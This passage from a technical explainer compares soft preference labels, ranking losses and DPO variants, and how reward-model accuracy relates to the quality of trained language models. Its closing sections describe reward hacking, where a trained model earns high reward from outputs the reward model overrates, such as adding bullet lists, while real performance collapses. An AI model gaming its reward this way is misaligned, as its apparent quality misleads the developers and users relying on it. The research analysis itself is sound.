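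With hard labels, training pushes hardest to widen the smallest reward gap, which here belongs to the pair with the weakest preference. The ranking loss widens the gaps for the strongest preferences and narrows the gap for the weakest, much as a soft label close to 0.5 would narrow it.

This can go wrong when the ranking is mistaken. If all four gaps start at zero, the ranking loss gives the weakest comparison a push of −0.28, towards the loser, until the stronger gaps have grown. In a ranking of two comparisons, the weaker one still gets a push towards the winner, of +0.17. Kaufmann and colleagues found a corresponding pattern when they used random strength signals. Accuracy fell sharply as they lengthened the rankings, and short rankings were much more robust to noise.

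### Measuring learned strength

Pairwise accuracy ignores the sizes of the reward gaps, and calibration depends on the overall scale of the scores. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). For random pairs of outputs, it is the correlation between the size of the true reward gap and the size of the predicted gap:

$$\text{PDC} = \operatorname{Corr}\bigl(|r_A - r_B|,\ |\hat r_A - \hat r_B|\bigr),$$

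where $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the learned score. A PDC of 1 means that the predicted sizes follow the true sizes exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Learned scores of 0, 10 and 30 give a PDC of 1, and so do scores of 0, −1 and −3, which reverse the order. The measure is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

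Kaufmann and colleagues intend PDC to separate strength from order, but it does so only partly. If the true rewards are evenly spaced, a model that scored the outputs by rank, as 1, 2, 3 and so on, would have a PDC of 1 without any direct information about strength. A model may therefore raise its PDC by improving its ordering. The measure also requires the true rewards, which real preference data do not contain. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest replacing them with the rewards from a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset when evaluating models trained on part of it.

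The simulated tests do have true rewards. Each training set contained only 50 comparisons, and simulated annotators worked at different speeds. In the first setting, choices and response times had no random errors. In the second, choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and times were noisy. The third used a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, which determines both the choice and the time. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

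| Simulated annotators | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, ResponseRank | Accuracy, shuffled times | PDC, hard labels | PDC, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random errors | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Hard labels alone gave a PDC of about 0.5. They carry some information about preference strength because one scoring function has to fit all the comparisons at once. Response times added more information. ResponseRank matched the final accuracy of hard labels with about 61% of the data in the first two settings and 83% under drift-diffusion.

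Uninformative response times made the results worse, as the column for shuffled times shows. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons from fast and slow annotators in one group, accuracy fell to between 70% and 73%, below the hard-label baseline in every setting.

### Results on human preferences

To test this with human annotations, Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on MultiPref, which has four human answers for each pair of outputs. They drew one of the four answers at random to decide the winner, as if the developer had collected only one, and repeated the experiment 30 times. They used agreement among the four annotators as the strength signal. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight preference as 0.5, positive for one output and negative for the other, and the agreement score is the absolute value of the average. For example, if three people clearly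 prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (3 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.63.

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (hard labels) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random | 47.7 |

With agreement as the signal, the method matched the hard-label result with about 30% fewer pairs. With 10% of the training pairs, the agreement-based model scored lower than the hard-label model (30.0 against 33.2). The two were level at 20%, and the agreement-based model took a clear lead only from about 40%. But on held-out MultiPref pairs, it was ahead at every size reported up to half of the data.

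Part of the gain on MultiPref came from reduced overfitting. Stopping hard-label training after two passes instead of three raised accuracy from 70.9% to 74.2%, and even random strength rankings raised it to 72.2%. Both changes lowered the RewardBench 2 score, to 51.1 with two passes and 47.7 with random rankings, so the gain on that benchmark depended on the information in the agreement scores.

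Response times performed no better than random rankings on RewardBench 2. In MultiPref, the recorded time includes rating several other qualities and writing justifications, so it is a poor measure of how quickly the annotator chose a winner. Within each annotator's answers, time had a correlation of only −0.08 with agreement, but 0.47 with text length. A dataset that records only the time taken to choose might give a better result.

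The 30% saving applies only to the number of pairs. The hard-label model used one annotation per pair and the agreement scores used four, so matching the hard-label model took about 2.8 times as many annotations (0.7 × 4). The experiment did not test using the extra annotations to label more pairs instead.

### The same agreement scores as soft labels

Agreement scores can also serve as soft labels, which allows a direct test of the ranking loss. Kaufmann and colleagues converted an agreement score $a$ into a label of $0.5 + a/2$ for the recorded winner and trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Accuracy was 0.2 points higher than with hard labels on MultiPref and 0.5 points higher on RewardBench 2, but neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.31).

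These labels can favor the response that fewer annotators preferred, because the winner comes from one random answer and the agreement score doesn't depend on which side that answer took. If three annotators clearly prefer B and one clearly prefers A, the score is 0.5. When the random answer is the vote for A, the soft label for A is 0.75, although only a quarter of the annotators chose it.

A second version corrected this by using the four annotators' average preference, including which response it favored. It gained 0.3 points on MultiPref (p = 0.06) and lost 0.4 on RewardBench 2 (p = 0.69), so the flaw is unlikely to explain why soft labels had so little effect. The successful ranking method also used the same agreement scores, with the same mismatch between winner and score.

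The gain was probably small in part because there were only four votes per label, whereas the larger gains in Liu and colleagues' experiment came from a strong teacher's exact probabilities. But the baseline used single random votes, and four votes should be much less noisy than one, so it would have been reasonable to expect a larger gain from the lower variance alone.

The conversion into probabilities may also have been wrong. If all four annotators slightly prefer A, the soft label is 0.75, the same as when three clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B. In the unanimous case, 0.75 probably understates how many people would choose A, but the cross-entropy loss still pushes the reward gap toward 1.10. The ranking loss sets no target for the gap and uses the score only to place the pair above or below others, so it works as long as the order of the scores is roughly right.

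The learning rate could matter as well. At a reward gap of zero, soft labels produce a smaller gradient than hard labels, while the ranking loss gives the strongest comparison in a ranking of four a gradient of size 0.80 instead of 0.50. Kaufmann and colleagues used the same settings for hard labels and the ranking loss, which they chose by hand using RewardBench 2 as a guide. They do not report a separate search for soft labels, which might have needed a higher learning rate or more training.

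Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a model on majority hard labels from the same four votes. These labels would have corrected many of the randomly chosen winners without using any measure of preference strength. Better winners alone probably do not explain the three-point gain from ranking, because the second soft-label version used the same votes and gained almost nothing. But majority labels would probably have been a stronger baseline than single random votes, because they are less noisy.

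## Does a better ordering lead to better outputs?

Whether a better ordering leads to better outputs depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that, in best-of-N sampling, no reward model can do better than one that orders every pair correctly, because such a model always gives the best candidate the highest score. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter.

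When a reward model ranks candidates imperfectly, the effect on the output depends on which candidates it misorders. If it swaps the worst two of four candidates, the user still gets the best one. If it swaps the best two, the user gets the second best, even though pairwise accuracy is five out of six in both cases.

Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the language model writes output $y$ before training, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from that starting point. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

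$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If A and B start out equally likely, a reward gap of Δ makes A $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as likely as B. With β = 1, a gap of 0.41 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and a gap of 2.20 gives 9 to 1. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a developer can correct uniform overconfidence by raising the penalty β.

Changing β cannot correct reward gaps whose relative sizes are wrong. In the earlier example, a reward model trained on accurate soft labels deducts 0.41 for wordiness and 2.20 for a factual error, so training the policy against it mostly removes errors. If the reward model deducted the same amount for both, training would use as much of the permitted drift to reduce wordiness as to remove errors.

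### Three versions of DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model by reversing the formula above and treating the change in an output's probability as its reward. The reward gap between A and B becomes

$$h = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right].$$

Training then minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss with $h$ in place of Δ. With β = 0.1, the model matches a label of 0.8 only when the odds of A over B have risen by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million. Small changes per token can produce this factor, because an output's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If the whole change fell on A and A had 100 tokens, each would have to become about 15% more likely.

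DPO with soft labels and the ordinary cross-entropy loss is called conservative DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes an alternative, geometric DPO. It replaces the probability of the preferred output with a weighted geometric average, $\pi(A)^z\,\pi(B)^{1-z}$, and swaps the exponents for the other output. The logarithm of the ratio between the two averages is $2z-1$ times the original, so the method simply multiplies the gap by $2z-1$ before calculating the loss. (This ignores the constants that would make the averages proper probabilities.)

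| Method | Loss for a label z of at least 0.5 | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with hard labels | $-\log\sigma(h)$ | $1-\sigma(h)$ |
| Conservative DPO | $-z\log\sigma(h)-(1-z)\log(1-\sigma(h))$ | $z-\sigma(h)$ |
| Geometric DPO | $-\log\sigma((2z-1)h)$ | $(2z-1)\bigl(1-\sigma((2z-1)h)\bigr)$ |

The next table gives the push for a close pair and a clear one.

| Method and label | Push at gap 0 | Push at gap 1 | Push at gap 3 |
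|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Conservative, 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.13 | −0.35 |
| Geometric, 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Conservative, 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Geometric, 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.26 | +0.06 |

The two soft-label methods give the same push when the gap is zero, but they differ as it grows. Conservative DPO widens the gap up to the target and narrows it beyond that point, while geometric DPO keeps widening it for any label above 0.5. The label in geometric DPO therefore doesn't set a target probability and works more like the weights on strong preferences in the previous section.

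Geometric weighting gives near-ties little influence at first, but at a gap of 3 it pushes the 0.6 pair apart harder than the 0.95 pair. If training ran long enough and each pair could move independently, the weaker preference would end up with the wider gap.

### Better ordering, worse outputs

The same paper compares the three methods on Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday goals such as seeing a movie, each with a step-by-step plan. The researchers paired about 60,000 human-written plans with plans from Google's PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L also judged the pairs to produce the soft labels, many of which were between 0.7 and 0.9. The hard labels marked whichever plan had the higher probability, so they lacked the noise of single votes. They then trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, with each method.

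They first tested how well each trained model ordered pairs by its implicit reward. Hard-label DPO ordered 94.0% of pairs correctly when they came from the same sources as the training data, but 61.6% when they compared PaLM 2-L with GPT-4 and 66.3% when they compared it with GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO was the most accurate on average across the three tests, and geometric DPO's accuracy dropped less than hard-label DPO's.

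The models ranked differently on output quality. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred each model's output to one from GPT-4. Each "new" pair combines a preferred answer from the original dataset with an answer from PaLM 2-L, so more of the labels fall in the middle of the range.

| Training data | Before preference training | Hard-label DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
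| Plasma Plan | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Helpfulness, new pairs | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmlessness, new pairs | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, new pairs | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpfulness, original pairs | 5.7% | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| Harmlessness, original pairs | 31.5% | 32.7% | 33.2% | 33.5% |
| Summaries, original pairs | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 6.4% |

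Of the three methods tested on Plasma Plan, the one with the best ordering produced by far the worst outputs. On the original pairs, where most labels were close to 0.5 or 1, the methods scored within 2.5 points of each other.

Counting wins also exaggerates the Plasma Plan result. If we average the judge's probabilities instead, hard-label DPO scores 54%, conservative DPO 45% and geometric DPO 56%, so many of the lost comparisons must have been close.

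### Why an accurate reward can leave the worse output on top

The paper attributes the result to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. Conservative DPO learns how strongly people prefer one output to another. But the researchers generated text by always taking the most likely next token, so the text depended on which output the model gave the highest probability.

They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible actions whose reward rises or falls in a straight line from the first to the last. The 500,000 training examples cluster around the 20th and 70th actions, one of which is in a low-reward region. Conservative DPO recovered the preference probabilities accurately, but the resulting model's most likely action still had a low reward. Hard-label and geometric DPO moved probability to the high-reward region.

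Suppose a language model has two possible answers and starts out writing the poor one three times as often as the good one, while 70% of people prefer the good one. The correct reward gap is 0.85, which multiplies the odds of the good answer by 2.33 when β = 1. Those odds rise from 1:3 to only 2.33:3, so the poor answer is still more likely. Training on hard labels would keep widening the gap until the good answer became more likely.

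The reward and the order in this example are both correct, but the penalty is too strong for a reward on this scale. Halving β would square the multiplier to 5.44 and put the good answer ahead. With a separate reward model, the developer can adjust the penalty after training the reward model, or use best-of-N sampling, which would return the good answer whenever it appeared among the candidates.

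The Plasma Plan gap could have a similar cause. The researchers compared several values of β for hard-label and geometric DPO and found that 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, but they ran conservative DPO at 0.1, following earlier work on DPO. A lower value would have set more distant targets and let the model move further from its starting point, so the comparison may understate how well conservative DPO can perform.

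### How far the result can be trusted

PaLM 2-L wrote one side of the training pairs, labelled them, judged the final outputs and chose which saved version of each model to test. A method that closely matched PaLM 2-L's preferences would therefore do well here even if people did not share them. On Plasma Plan, PaLM 2-L agreed with human judgments on 81.3% of 861 pairs, so it could still have systematic preferences that people do not share.

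Length could be one of them. The judge's instructions called for complete and informative plans. In the two examples the paper prints for both methods, hard-label DPO produced plans of six and eight steps, while conservative DPO produced plans of three and six. Two examples are weak evidence, but a preference for longer plans would fit the results.

Each setting also had only one training run. The paper reports that geometric averaging beat the other methods at a significance level of 0.01, but that test cannot measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Conservative DPO's 30-point deficit on Plasma Plan is probably too large to be chance, especially since it also trailed by about 20 points or more on two variants of the dataset. Geometric DPO's six-point lead over hard-label DPO could more easily be chance.

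### Soft scores as a penalty on confidence

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses soft labels to make DPO even more cautious. Its method, DPO-PRO, assumes that each soft label $z$ may be wrong by up to $\sqrt{\rho z(1-z)}$, where $\rho$ is a setting the developer chooses. It then trains on the label in that range that most contradicts the model's current prediction.

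They prove that this is the same as adding a penalty to the DPO loss for the pair:

$$L_{\text{PRO}} = L(z,h) + \sqrt{\rho z(1-z)}\;|h|.$$

The formula leaves out a cap that keeps the label between 0 and 1. The penalty is largest for labels near 0.5 and disappears for labels of 0 or 1, so with hard labels the method is ordinary DPO. With soft labels, $L(z,h)$ is the conservative loss, and the penalty shrinks the target gaps further. At ρ = 0.1, the target gap for a label of 0.9 falls from 2.20 to 1.42, and every label between about 0.35 and 0.65 becomes a tie.

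The main test used UltraFeedback and a small language model, Phi-3-mini. Kim, Verma and colleagues took the true probabilities from a reward model and mixed each one with its opposite to simulate noise. The table shows the share of outputs that scored higher than the preferred answer in the dataset.

| Method | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
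| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The last column is an odd test of robustness because 60% noise makes every label favour the wrong output. For example, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.42. All of these labels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 treats labels in that range as ties. It does better than DPO there because it learns almost nothing from them.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs instead, DPO-PRO did slightly worse than DPO when there was no noise (40–43% against 44%) and slightly better when there was 60% noise. In a second experiment, language models wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme. Without noise, DPO won 55% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35%. With 30% noise, DPO won 45% and DPO-PRO won 64%. Noisier labels should not nearly double a method's win rate, so chance probably affected these figures a lot.

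### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained model?

Some developers still prefer a separate reward model to DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses reinforcement learning with an existing Skywork reward model so that the language model learns from rewards on its own outputs instead of from a fixed set of pairs. For these developers, the question is whether a more accurate reward model produces a better language model.

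An early study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues tested both uses with RewardBench 2, the harder benchmark, on which a reward model mostly picks one right answer out of four. For best-of-N sampling, they had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The models varied widely in ability, so this doesn't mean that a difference of one or two points in score would noticeably change the quality of the chosen answers.

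The reinforcement learning experiments used 17 different reward models to train the same starting model. The starting model averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced language models that scored about as well as the DPO model. In the experiments described earlier, soft labels rarely changed accuracy by more than five points, so an improvement of that size might not show up after reinforcement learning but still help best-of-N sampling.

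Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly for another reason. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model were built from different base models or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own language model, rather than download the reward model with the highest score.

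### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Razin and colleagues explain part of this through reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the outputs a language model is likely to write. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such outputs. If A and B are equally likely, the push on A from reinforcement learning is a quarter of the reward gap, so a gap of 0.41 gives 0.10 and a gap of 2.20 gives 0.55. When all the likely outputs have nearly the same score, training barely changes the language model, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

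They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. For a simplified language model that can adjust each output separately, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, if the inaccurate one scores a good output far above the rest.

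To test this, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its preferences. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, from the language model's own outputs, or from a mixture. The researchers also made a reward model with a perfect ordering by shrinking the gaps between the true scores. The table shows some of these reward models, with their scores rescaled to a common range.

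| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, some learned reward models even raised it more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of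 reward models, and the one for accuracy is negative partly because the squeezed model was built to be accurate and slow.

Soft labels could help or hurt here. They bring the scores of close pairs together, which does little harm if the outputs are about equally good. But if a judge's position bias produces labels near 0.5 for outputs that differ in quality, the reward model loses the spread in scores that training needs. Razin and colleagues suggest that larger margins might increase reward variance, but these would push the scores of close pairs apart, the opposite of what soft labels do. Scaling up all the scores did not help in their preliminary tests, possibly because it also amplifies the noise in the gradient.

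### Mistakes that help and mistakes that hurt

Some ranking errors can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the simplest case, where outputs do not affect each other, reinforcement learning changes an output's score inside the language model in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. The score of a mediocre output that the model often writes can therefore grow much faster than that of an excellent one it rarely writes.

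Suppose a language model writes a poor answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.244. Training pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This push is 0.139 for the mediocre answer and 0.008 for the excellent one, so mediocre answers become more common first. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer 0, the push towards it becomes slightly negative and the push towards the excellent answer rises to 0.010. The reward model's pairwise accuracy is lower, but the language model now moves directly towards the excellent answer.

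Other errors, such as wrong scores for outputs that the language model almost never writes, make almost no difference. Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. Across several datasets and families of language models, these versions usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

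### Over-optimization

Accuracy matters more as training continues. A language model trained to keep raising its score eventually produces outputs that the reward model overrates, and the real quality of its outputs stops improving or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking. Razin and colleagues saw it when they trained for longer with learned reward models. Language models trained with the more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with less drift from the starting model, which is one reason to want a better ordering even when it doesn't speed up training.

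Over-optimization can also occur in DPO, where hard labels widen the implicit reward gap without limit. In the Plasma Plan experiment, hard-label DPO widened the gap much more than the two soft-label methods did. It still beat conservative DPO easily, so the wider gap alone did not ruin the outputs. The harm was clearer when the language model labelled its own new outputs during training. Rounding its uncertain preferences to hard labels made the results worse, while geometric DPO, which largely ignores uncertain pairs, did best.

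Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how soon they fail. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better answer. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, with 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. The researchers then used each as the judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. Performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

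Lai and colleagues trace the difference to correct choices made for bad reasons, such as preferring a comforting reply because it contains a bulleted list. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, the reasoning did not match for 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20% of Qwen3-14B's. A language model trained against RRM-32B can earn a high reward by adding lists. The two judges also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. Unlike an ordinary reward model, neither judge gives each output a single score.

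Further training that rewarded only correct choices did not reliably fix the reasoning. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with mismatched reasoning also rose, from 40% to 47%. When the training also rewarded matching the reference explanation, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share fell to 29%. Soft labels, like hard ones, don't record why people preferred a reply. A vote share of 0.9 shows that 90% of voters preferred the comforting reply, but not whether they liked its sympathy or its bullet points.
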